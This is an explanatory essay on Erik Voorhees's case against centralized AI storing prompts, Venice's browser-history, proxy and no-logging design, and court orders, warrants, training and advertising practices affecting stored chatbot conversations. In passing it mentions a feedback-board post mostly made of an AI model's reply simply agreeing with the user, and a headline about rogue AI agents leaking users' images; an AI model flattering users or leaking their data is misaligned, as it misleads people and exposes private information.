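# Erik Voorhees on AI and Privacy: The Surveillance Argument and Venice's No-Logging Design

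## Voorhees's case against giving prompts to centralized AI

Erik Voorhees is an American cryptocurrency entrepreneur who since May 2024 has run Venice, an AI service he offers as a private alternative to ChatGPT. He argues that people tell AI systems things they would tell nobody else, that the companies behind those systems keep this information, and that it will eventually reach someone the user never intended. To prevent this, Venice stores conversation history in the user's browser and sends requests through a proxy, a server that relays them under its own address, to machines that Venice says keep no record of them.

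Voorhees came to this from Bitcoin. In 2012 he launched Satoshi Dice, a gambling game that, according to CoinDesk's *Erik Voorhees* (2024), once accounted for half of all Bitcoin transactions, and he later founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift. His cause in those years was "the separation of money and state". In remarks that appear in Coinivore's *The Purpose Of Cryptocurrency Is To Separate Money From The State* (2017), he predicted that voters would never bring this about and that cryptocurrency would do it anyway, by offering an alternative that wins in the market. He acted on the idea at ShapeShift. When regulators pressed the company, he gave up its central ownership and decentralized the platform, as a sympathetic libertarian essay recounts, The Advocates of Self-Government's *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?*

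Voorhees announced Venice on 10 May 2024 as something like ChatGPT or Claude "without all the Orwellian stuff". The launch essay, "The Separation of Mind and State", applied the old slogan to AI. Axios described it as linking the separation of church and state to a separation of the state and AI. Voorhees also objects to the content restrictions in mainstream chatbots, which he regards as censorship of speech that has no victim. He co-founded Venice with Jesse Proudman, a college classmate who had earlier sold a cloud computing company to IBM. GeekWire reported in 2025 that Venice had more than 850,000 registered users, with more than 50,000 using it daily.

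### What a chatbot company receives

Users of an ordinary chatbot usually sign in to an account that holds at least an email address and often payment details. They then send a prompt, which is the text, image or file they want the model to work on. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but software on the company's servers decrypts it, joins it to the earlier turns of the conversation and passes it to a model. During inference, when the model runs to produce a response, its software usually needs the prompt in readable form, so whoever controls the machine could read it too.

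The company decides what happens to the data after the response. Its servers normally log the requests they handle, with or without the content. Even a log without content holds metadata, such as the account, IP address, time, model chosen and prompt length. The company also stores the conversation so that the user can come back to it, and keeps the copy for as long as its retention policy specifies.

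Voorhees uses "centralized AI" to mean services such as ChatGPT, where one company runs the model and holds the accounts and conversations. Inference requires a machine to process the prompt for a few seconds, but it does not require keeping a copy. A provider can promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that it will not keep prompts and responses after completing a request. A user can also avoid the provider altogether by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

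### The steps of the argument

Voorhees makes his case in pieces, across several interviews, and a few of the pieces come from his colleagues. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Prompts reveal more than people's earlier traces online. On 20 March 2026, in a public conversation available as a transcript in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026), Voorhees said that people post on social media intending others to see it. What they type to an AI they often intend for no one, and it can be deeply personal or a business secret.
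2. The company that receives prompts keeps them and ties them to an identity. Voorhees treats this as ordinary commercial behaviour: in the same conversation he said that every normal technology company uses what it learns about its users to grow. Venice's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, told GeekWire in 2025 that people should have access to AI that "isn't going to be attached to your identity forever".
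3. Others will get at what the company keeps. Hackers are one route. On a 2024 podcast from Unchained, a cryptocurrency outlet, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor described the histories that AI services hold as "honeypots". Commerce is another: in the abstract of a talk on 14 November 2024, Devcon's *The Future of AI* (2024), Baker-Taylor warned of companies able to "manipulate and monetize private user data". Voorhees himself worries most about the state, which in March 2026 he called "the most powerful adversary" anyone might face.
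4. A promise to delete does not help. His example, also from March 2026, was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It lets people ask a company to erase their data, while other rules, he said, oblige companies to hold the same data for the government.
5. The only protection, then, is never to collect. "Zero knowledge is the best knowledge" was how he put it on 26 April 2025 in an interview with Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. A Venice help page by Jack, *How is Venice different from ChatGPT, Claude, or other AI services?*, applies the same thought to the company: Venice cannot share conversations with corporations or governments "because it doesn't have it".

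Some of these claims describe how things already are, and others predict what companies and governments will do. They rest on a view of politics that a reader could reject while still accepting most of them.

The claim about intimacy is a factual one, and it has support from people with no commercial interest in it. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (August 2026) observed that chatbots can draw out disclosures that search engines and social networks often do not. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a chat as a transcript of a person's thoughts in real time, attached to a digital identity and a location. These are informed judgements, and neither source measures how much more people disclose. Voorhees also chose an easy comparison, since nobody expects a public post to be private. People have long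 typed their symptoms into search boxes, and a private message to a friend can be as candid as anything in a chatbot's history. The better reason to think chatbots differ is that they reply, which lets them draw the user on in a way a search box cannot. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the easier it becomes to ask for further private details in a way that feels natural.

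Standard AI products do keep conversations under a user's account, but practices vary more than Voorhees implies. Axios found that some services train on conversations only with permission, while others require users to opt out, and that many let users delete individual memories. Apple handles what it can on the user's device and says the system that receives harder requests uses the data only to answer them. Meta, which reserves some of the broadest rights over user data, has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" that stores no data. If these companies' claims are true, a large company can run the model without keeping the conversation.

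Voorhees and his ally Illia Polosukhin differ somewhat on why AI companies would hoard prompts. Polosukhin is a founder of NEAR AI, which supplies Venice with encryption technology. In their March 2026 conversation, he argued that AI developers are moving to synthetic data and purpose-built training environments, and that most users' data isn't very interesting to them. If he is right, training gives companies a weaker reason to hoard prompts than people often suppose, though advertising and personalization would remain as reasons.

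The weakest prediction is that companies will sell the data. Baker-Taylor's word was "monetize", and a company can make money from a conversation by matching advertisements to it, without passing the text to anyone. That may be objectionable, but it is a different harm from a stranger reading the transcript. The predictions about theft and government demands are more straightforward, because events can show whether they are right. Voorhees also predicts that governments will not permit private AI as it grows, and that European governments will outlaw it first and the United States last. If he is right, his remedy is limited, because the protection Venice sells lasts only as long as the law allows it.

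Voorhees brought his political premise from Bitcoin. "Central powers have always sought to capture and control" the systems a society depends on, he told Chris, and machine intelligence is the latest of them. In March 2026 he argued more specifically that an AI can serve the individual who uses it, the company that runs it, or the state, but only one of the three. As stated, this can't be right, since Venice is a company that runs AI and claims to serve the individual. A bank also serves its customers while reporting some of their transactions to the authorities. His argument needs only the weaker claim that when the interests of user, company and state conflict, whoever holds the records has the advantage, which seems hard to dispute.

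The premise matters most in the choice of remedy. Bogen shares much of Voorhees's worry. She said of companies that know their users well that, without robust privacy protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to ...". Voorhees wants no such rules. He thinks the law need only leave people free to hide things from the state, from companies and from each other, and he called the GDPR a charade. His evidence for calling it that is thin. He points to a real gap, since the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that another law obliges a company to keep. But he named no law that obliges a chatbot company to keep conversations, and an exception to a right does not make the right worthless. Someone could accept everything he says about intimacy and risk and still prefer strict limits on data retention, with a warrant requirement for the police.

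### Whether the conclusion follows

Voorhees moves rather quickly from the fact that others *can* obtain a stored conversation to the claim that they *will*. The likelihood depends on how long the conversation is stored. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance each year that thieves copy a company's whole archive. A conversation stored for ten years then has about an 18 percent chance of being stolen (one minus 0.98 to the tenth power), and one stored for thirty years has about a 45 percent chance. Voorhees is therefore right that indefinite retention turns a small risk into a large one. But a conversation that the company erases after thirty days has only about a 1 in 600 chance of being stolen. Deleting conversations promptly removes nearly all of this particular risk if the company actually does it, so his argument depends heavily on his distrust of deletion promises.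 The calculation also leaves out government demands, which target particular people. A user whom the police already suspect faces much worse odds than the average user.

One way to defend the argument is to treat the possibility of exposure as the harm itself. Loeb & Loeb argue that the power of governments and courts to seize chats, and of companies to sell them, threatens intellectual independence whether or not anyone uses it in a given case. The Advocates of Self-Government give the example of a journalist under an authoritarian regime who stops asking a chatbot about corruption because each question might become evidence. This defense is strong for that journalist but harder to apply to most users, given Voorhees's own statement in March 2026 that most people don't care about privacy. People who don't care are not censoring themselves. They face the ordinary risk that something goes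 wrong later, and the seriousness of that risk depends a good deal on how likely it is.

The argument also applies to Venice wherever Venice or its suppliers handle readable prompts. NEAR AI writes that in Venice's standard design, the processor handling a request can see the plain text of that conversation, though not the user's identity or history. Venice acknowledges in its documentation that in its Anonymous mode, which sends prompts to an outside provider, the provider can still see the content. Removing the user's name helps less if the prompt includes a CV or a medical letter, which can identify them. Voorhees told Chris that Venice also knows a user's email and IP address, and added that both can easily be pseudonymous.

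Users cannot see whether a company is storing their prompts, so they have to trust a promise not to keep them much as they would trust a promise to delete them. Voorhees conceded this in March 2026, when he said Venice had always been private, "but we didn't have a way to prove that". He presented the encrypted modes Venice launched that month as a way to stop relying on his word, as users of the original design had done for almost two years. If Venice keeps its promise, a thief or a court looking for last year's conversations will find none, whereas a company that deletes prompts on a schedule still holds the most recent ones. Neither promise protects users if the company is ordered to start recording future prompts.

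Under a strict reading of "never collect," users would run an open-weight model on their own computers instead of using Venice, so no company would receive their prompts. They would need suitable hardware and would often have to accept a less capable model. Most people will not do this, and Venice serves those who want to keep most of the convenience of centralized AI.

Voorhees has a financial interest in this argument because he sells the alternative he recommends. Venice charges for its service and has a cryptocurrency token, VVV. Voorhees said in April 2025 that someone who stakes 1 percent of the tokens, or locks them up with the system, receives 1 percent of the capacity of Venice's API, which other software uses to send it prompts. The holder keeps that share as the capacity grows and earns more tokens. That capacity is likely to become more valuable as distrust of centralized AI grows.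 Venice announced on 1 July 2026 that it had raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Voorhees's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and he held the underlying politics long before he had an AI company. He also says the design puts Venice at a disadvantage. In March 2026, he said that not saving prompts is technically easy, but that it is hard to learn nothing about who the customers are or which models work for which questions when every competitor knows. His interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, the most important being that Venice's own machines keep nothing.

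## Venice's original design: browser history, a proxy and no logs

Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder learns she is pregnant and asks Venice whether to stop taking it. Over the past half hour, she has told the model her age, her diagnosis and the name of her hospital. Venice sends her question by the route it has used since its launch, now called Private mode.

### From the browser to the GPU and back

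Jack writes in Venice's help page *Who can access my data and chat conversations?* that before a user presses send, the saved conversation is stored only in her browser, in encrypted form.

A model doesn't retain earlier turns of a conversation, so the browser has to resend them with each new question. Venice defines the main part of an API request as "a list of messages comprising the conversation so far". In a ten-turn conversation, the browser sends the first message ten times, and the tenth request can contain nearly everything the user has said. Venice's developer guide, *Prompt Caching*, gives an example of a conversation with Anthropic's Claude. The second request is 11,031 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 10,938 of those tokens repeat the first request, including the standing instructions to the model.

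The browser sends all this over an encrypted HTTPS connection to Venice's proxy, where the encryption ends and Venice's software handles the text in readable form. Venice's *Privacy*, part of its current documentation, lists web search, memory and summaries among the functions that need readable text on the server side. In March 2026, Venice began applying content moderation to requests from free users, according to its *Change Log* (2026). If she had attached a hospital letter as a PDF before the summer of 2026, a server would have extracted the text. The browser now does this itself, according to Venice's *Changelog* (2026), which covers August.

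None of this breaks the no-logging promise, but it does mean that Venice could read her question if it chose to.

The proxy next removes her identity. *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026), a proposed rewrite of Venice's documentation, describes this step most fully. In Private mode, Aquino writes, the machine running the model gets only the "raw prompt context", with no user ID, IP address or account information. The GPU then processes her question as plain text and streams the response back through the proxy to her browser, which saves it. Aquino says the GPU's memory is then purged and nothing goes to disk. Voorhees told Chris the same thing in 2025: "Once a prompt is processed, it's purged."

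"Purged" needs a qualification because of caching. Each request begins with the same text as the one before, so a server can save work by keeping the processed form of that text for a while. Venice gives typical cache lifetimes of five to ten minutes, and an hour for Google's Gemini. Developers can also request up to 24 hours on models that support it. Aquino argues that caching in memory is consistent with zero data retention (ZDR), since the data never reaches a disk and the server deletes it when it needs the space. That seems fair for five minutes but is harder to accept for a full day, although a developer has to request that setting.

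### Who sees the text and who knows the user

The table compares an ordinary chatbot with Venice's Private and Anonymous modes.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Venice, Private mode | Venice, Anonymous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the readable text | The chatbot company | Venice's proxy, then the GPU host | Venice's proxy, then the outside provider |
| Who knows the account | The chatbot company | Venice | Venice |
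| Who sees the user's IP address | The chatbot company | Venice | Venice |
| Who keeps the text afterwards | The chatbot company, under its retention policy | Nobody, if Venice and the GPU host keep their promises | The outside provider, under its own policy |

Venice's proxy briefly handles both the user's question and her identity. Her privacy depends on Venice keeping only her identity, and on the GPU host never receiving it.

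Venice does keep metadata, and more of it than its simpler help pages suggest. Jack says in *Where do you save my personal information and conversation of data?* that the company collects no identifying information apart from email and IP address. Venice's documentation has a longer list of what it may process, including account or wallet identifiers, the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens, and browser or device information. Aquino adds product events such as signing in or deleting a chat, and says that Customer.io, which handles Venice's emails, receives the user's email address and some of these events.

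For the woman in the example, such records could show that her account sent a long request to a particular model at two in the morning from her home connection, but not that the request concerned lithium. She could leave fewer records by using the free tier, which required no account or email when Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reviewed Venice in August 2025. For anyone who wants to reveal less, Aquino recommends a VPN and a disposable email address or a crypto wallet.

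The arrangement became more complicated when Venice added other companies' models. An earlier version of its privacy page described a single route, in which Venice forwarded requests to GPUs run by "a collection of decentralized providers". Venice then announced in its *Change Log November 25th* (2025) that it "now hosts all leading frontier models", and added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The word "hosts" was imprecise, because none of these models is open-weight and Venice has to pass the prompts on to another company's service. Venice told users that it anonymizes these requests.

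The outside provider receives the text under Venice's credentials, treats Venice as the customer, and may keep the text. Aquino compiled the providers' retention periods as of February 2026: up to 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI, 30 days at xAI, 55 days at Google, and 90 days at MiniMax, a Chinese developer. She found no documented period for Moonshot, another Chinese developer. In Anonymous mode, then, only Venice follows Voorhees's rule of never collecting user data, because the outside provider still collects the question, though without the user's name.

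Her prompt may still identify her, since she has mentioned her hospital, her age and a fairly unusual combination of diagnosis and pregnancy. If she gave her name in the first message, the browser sends it again with every later question in that conversation. A proxy can't remove these details without rewriting the prompt.

An outside provider may hold a user's text with its length and arrival time, while Venice holds account identifiers with the time, model and token count of each request. Anyone who obtained both sets of records, by theft or by a court order to each company, could probably match many of the texts to accounts. In Private mode, there should be no stored text to match.

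Anonymous mode may not remove every identifier. Venice's API reference describes an optional field in which a developer can enter an identifier for the person using the developer's app. Venice combines it with "the Venice user id when attributing the request to upstream providers". This suggests that some user-linked code may reach outside companies, though the reference doesn't specify which models this applies to or whether Venice scrambles the code first. A scrambled code would be compatible with the promise to hide the user's identity, but it would still let a provider tell that a hundred different questions came from the same person, who would then be much easier to identify than from a single question.

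The meaning of the Private label has also changed. In Aquino's draft, it meant an open-weight model running on GPUs that Venice manages, and xAI's Grok 4.1 was an Anonymous model. By August 2026, Venice was listing Grok 4.6 as Private, while Claude Fable 5.1 remained Anonymous. Venice probably has a zero-retention agreement with whoever runs Grok, because it now defines Private mode as "Zero data retention, contract-enforced". A user who reads "Private" as "on Venice's own machines" may be mistaken.

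### Keeping the history on the device

With no archive at Venice to steal or demand, anyone who wants to read the woman's history would normally have to get hold of her laptop. She would be more likely to notice that than to learn of a request made to a company.

Storing the history in the browser moves the risk to the user's laptop. Encrypting it on disk helps against someone who copies the files without the key, but the browser has to decrypt the conversations to display them. A partner who shares the computer, or a police officer holding it unlocked, can probably open Venice and read them. A woman hiding a pregnancy from the people she lives with might be safer with her history on a company's server.

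Local history is also easy to lose. Jack warns that content "may be wiped at any time" for reasons outside Venice's control, and tells users to save copies of anything they want to keep. Clearing the browser's stored data deletes the conversations. Jack explains in *Why don't my chats show across devices when I am logged in?* that they also don't appear on a user's phone or in a second browser.

Venice has since added encrypted backups, which partly change this design. Jack explains in *How do Encrypted Backups on Venice Work?* that a paying user chooses a password, the device encrypts the history with it, and Venice stores the result in chunks. A user can have up to five backups at a time, each expires after 90 days, and Venice cannot recover one if the user forgets the password. In August 2026 Venice extended backups to its mobile app, covering media as well as chats.

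With a backup, the woman can restore her history after clearing her browser, or move it to a new phone. Her old laptop is as exposed as before. The backup also puts a copy of her conversations on Venice's infrastructure, which the original design avoided. Venice can't read the copy without her password, but a thief or a court could obtain the copy and try passwords for as long as they liked, so it is about as secure as her password.

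In *Storage Options Not Local*, an anonymous post on Venice's feedback board from early 2026, a user complains that the backup option does not make clear that the data leaves the device. Most of the post is an AI model's reply agreeing with the user, which is weak evidence. But the complaint is reasonable, because people who chose Venice for its local history storage could easily take "backup" to mean a file on their own disk.

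Sharing a chat creates another stored copy. The browser encrypts the conversation before uploading it, and Venice keeps the encrypted copy for 14 days, according to Aquino. The decryption key is in the link, so anyone with the link can read the chat.

With these exceptions, the claim that Venice holds no readable history is plausible. Jack's help pages go further, stating that all conversation data "remains solely on your device" and that no one at Venice and no third party can access a user's chats. Both statements fit the saved history but not a question on its way to a model, because the proxy handles the question and the GPU reads it.

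### What users can check for themselves

Anyone can check parts of the design with the developer tools in an ordinary browser. These tools show what a site has stored on the device, so the woman could confirm that her history is there. She could then log in from a second browser and find the history missing. The tools also list every connection the page makes, so she could see what her browser sends to Venice and whether it sends her text anywhere else, such as to an analytics company.

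The responses and traffic look the same to the user whether the proxy records every prompt or none. The missing history in the second browser proves only that Venice doesn't show her a central copy. She can't see whether the proxy strips her identity before passing the request on, or what happens on the GPU host, whose operator could save prompts without Venice knowing.

Reviewers noticed this early. Bankless was friendly to Venice in its 2025 review but reminded readers that they were "still trusting that the GPU nodes" did not log their data. Open Source Reviews' *Best AI Inference Providers Curated by GitHub Users*, a comparison of thirteen options, said more bluntly, "no third-party audits, trust required". It still ranked Venice third, behind running a model on one's own hardware and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton. The ranking adds little evidence about logging,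 because the verification it cites for Venice is Venice's own description of its architecture. Users on privacy forums were also sceptical, and a competitor pointed out that customers cannot verify the code on Venice's servers.

The lack of an audit is not evidence that Venice was logging prompts. The same objection applies to most promises of zero retention, including those that large AI companies make to business customers. The objection matters more for Venice because privacy is the main thing it sells.

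The other complaint was that nobody could tell whose GPUs these were. Voorhees had described them to Chris as "decentralized compute resources", but decentralization is not an obvious benefit for privacy. Spreading requests over many hosts may stop any one of them from seeing all of a user's conversations, but it also increases the number of operators the user has to trust. In early 2026 an anonymous customer asked on the feedback board, in a post titled *no bs answer, please*, whether Venice itself ran open-weight models such as GLM or passed prompts to a company like Z.ai, GLM's developer. The customer had liked Venice's results best of the services they tried, but had cancelled their subscription because the privacy answers got "more obtuse" the more they read. About three months later the board still listed the post as a new submission.

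Aquino's draft comes closest to an answer. It says Venice operates the software that runs on "a fleet of GPUs across multiple infrastructure providers", and that these providers have signed ZDR agreements. This is much better than sending prompts to Z.ai, but it fits poorly with the draft's claim that "no third party is involved", since other companies supply the machines. Aquino also wrote that Venice was pursuing outside audits. The encrypted modes that Venice launched the following month were a more direct response.

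Aquino called the guarantees "architectural", meaning they do not rest on a policy commitment alone. Venice now describes Private mode as "contract-enforced", which is more modest and more accurate. A contract gives Venice a legal claim against a GPU host that keeps prompts, but only if Venice finds out. The woman who asked about lithium is not a party to that contract and would probably never learn that a host had broken it.

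## What has happened to stored AI conversations since 2024

Voorhees predicted that AI companies would keep and sell people's conversations, and that governments would obtain them. When he launched Venice in May 2024, chatbots were too new for anyone to test these predictions. There is much more evidence now, most of it about OpenAI.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In early 2025, a ChatGPT user who deleted a conversation could expect it to disappear from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for training models on its articles, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered even "temporary" chats, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted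 chats*.

OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users and conflicted with European data protection law. Dataconomy reported that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service let it preserve data to meet legal requirements.

The order affected some customers more than others. The table follows the product list in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

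| OpenAI product | Normal retention | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; up to 30 days after deletion | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrator decides; up to 30 days after deletion | No |
| API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
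| API with zero data retention | None | No |

The last row is probably the best evidence for Voorhees's rule of never collecting data, and it comes from his largest competitor. OpenAI told its zero-retention customers that the order didn't affect their data "because it is not stored". Ordinary users could do no more than delete their chats, and OpenAI kept those chats anyway. But the judge also excluded Enterprise customers, whose conversations OpenAI does store, and a narrower order would have spared most consumers too.

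The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides, set out in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to several dozen websites that the publishers named, including parler.com and deccanherald.com. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

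Under the agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep the set-aside conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement doesn't state a reason, but it was probably European data protection law, which OpenAI had raised from the start. Voorhees calls that law a charade. The law did not stop OpenAI from holding Europeans' deleted chats over the summer, but it probably helped end the requirement to keep them, while Americans' chats stayed in storage.

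In November 2025, a separate order from Judge Wang went further by requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning in part that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. A protective order limits who may read the sample. Still, even without names and email addresses, a chat that mentions a rare illness or describes a workplace could identify someone, and none of the users had a say.

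The largest known forced disclosure of chatbot conversations went to the opposing side in a copyright lawsuit, not to the thieves, advertisers or government Voorhees had warned about.

### What the companies keep and who reads it

According to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026), most major chatbots now train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms this for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

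In 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose whether their chats could be used for training. According to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, if a user agrees, Anthropic may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years. Google's policy as of 2025 was to keep Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. If a human reviewer had looked at a chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, even after the user deleted the original.

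People reportedly read stored chats at OpenAI too. In September 2026, Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, described Project Lilly, a programme for which OpenAI had reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to read transcripts, some containing personal information. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users then filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI will presumably point to its terms, but many people who know that a company stores their chats would still be surprised to learn that a contractor might read one.

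Retention terms can also become less protective. In June 2026, Anthropic gave itself the right to keep customers' data from Fable, its flagship model, to detect misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that some large customers responded by limiting which models their staff may use and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect metadata from corporate customers, though both say they don't train on it. These customers have lawyers and negotiated contracts, but they still can't tell exactly what the AI companies are collecting.

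### The mathematicians' drafts

The most public argument about stored prompts began in September 2026 over work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related questions. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved Navier–Stokes.

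OpenAI had started work a week earlier, on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the two men. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. They told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer.

Forlini (2026) wrote in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* that the mathematicians accused OpenAI of combing through their logs to steal their work. But Buckmaster himself wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*).

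OpenAI replied in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Mills (2026) reported the same admission in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

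The second reply covers the pair's breakthrough on 15 August but not the earlier months of drafts, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. The mathematics doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, while Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's.

The rumour alone may explain the timing. Willison (2026) suggested in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that just knowing an unpublished solution exists could now prompt a company to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first. That seems more likely than a deliberate search of customer logs, for which no evidence has appeared. Willison also asked what companies mean when they say they use data "to improve model performance". OpenAI's first answer suggests that the company could not immediately say where the pair's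 data had gone.

Venice's token, VVV, rose to a record $27 that week. Yellow News linked the price to the dispute in its headline, *Venice Token Hits Record $27 After NYU Mathematician Confronts OpenAI* (2026). The link is plausible, since VVV stands to gain when people distrust OpenAI, but the price reflects traders' expectations, and one headline can't establish why they bought.

Venice probably wouldn't have helped the mathematicians much. If they had used an OpenAI model through Venice's Anonymous mode, OpenAI would still have received the drafts, and it might have guessed who wrote them because so few people could have. OpenAI's terms for business customers would have protected the drafts from being used for training, but the mathematicians could have had those terms without Venice. Private mode would have kept the drafts from OpenAI, but the mathematicians couldn't have used OpenAI's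 models in that mode.

### Selling chats and selling advertisements

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. Under the terms it announced, it selects advertisements based on the topic of the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, past chats. Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an advertisement. OpenAI said it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

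If OpenAI keeps to these terms, a person who asks about debt may see a loan advertisement, but the lender won't learn what the person wrote. If the person clicks, though, the lender can guess what sort of conversation brought them there. The terms also give OpenAI a commercial reason to remember what people tell it, and this part of Voorhees's complaint has held up best.

OpenAI's lawyers describe its terms less reassuringly than its advertising announcement did. In August 2026, the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms stating that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Disclosure is broader than sale and would include giving transcripts to contractors, but the motion could still give readers a rather different idea of how private ChatGPT is than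 the announcement does.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have sold users' conversations. The best-documented trade in chatbot conversations involved a browser extension. In December 2025, the security firm Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users, was copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and passing them to an affiliated data broker. The extension read the text in the browser, so it could collect conversations whether or not the AI company stored them. A similar extension could read Venice chats.

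### Warrants and privilege

American police can get chatbot records much as they get email, by serving a warrant on the company. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for data about a ChatGPT user. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts. They asked OpenAI to identify the person who had typed those prompts.

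This demand was targeted, since it concerned one suspect and a judge had approved it. But the investigators had the words and asked who had written them, which works only if a company keeps every user's words in searchable form. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked about a banned protest.

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data. In the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, it received 71 requests and disclosed information about 132 accounts. The numbers have very likely grown since then. The public counts are incomplete because American law allows companies to report national-security demands only in broad ranges. No public evidence shows a government collecting chatbot conversations in bulk.

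In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether the law protects a person's chats with an AI about their legal troubles as it would protect a talk with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, including to the government. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as her own preparation for the case, which a separate rule protects. Neither ruling binds other courts.

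Rakoff's reasoning gives Voorhees some support, because an AI company's retention terms helped defeat a claim of confidentiality. A service that kept nothing might do better on that point, though its users still would not be communicating with a lawyer. But agents found Heppner's documents on devices they had seized from him, which is where Venice's local history would also have been stored.

### Why companies keep records

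AI companies have better reasons to keep conversations than Voorhees usually acknowledges. Most users want to reopen last month's conversation on another device, and Venice added encrypted backups to meet that demand. Training on real conversations improves the models, and users who object can opt out. A company in a lawsuit also can't lawfully destroy evidence.

Detecting abuse is the most serious reason to store conversations. Someone planning an attack may ask questions over several weeks that look harmless one at a time. After a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent content and had decided not to tell the police. Canadian officials were furious that OpenAI had not shared what it knew. A company that stored nothing would have had much less to report.

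Voorhees can answer most of this. Chat history can be stored on the user's device, and a company has no duty to preserve records it never made. Opt-outs help only people who find the setting, and in 2025 they did not protect users whose deleted chats fell under the court's order. His answer on abuse is weaker, because his objection to censoring victimless speech doesn't apply when there are victims. Venice could screen each request as it arrives, as it now does for free users, without storing it. That would catch a single alarming prompt but probably miss a pattern spread over a month.

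The large companies may be able to avoid part of this trade-off. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which is meant to stop even the provider from reading prompts, as Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

### How the predictions have fared

Voorhees was right about storage. AI companies keep consumers' conversations by default, and the 2025 order showed that a court can suspend a promise to delete them without asking the users. The order did not affect businesses that had negotiated zero retention, which supports his remedy, although that protection came from OpenAI.

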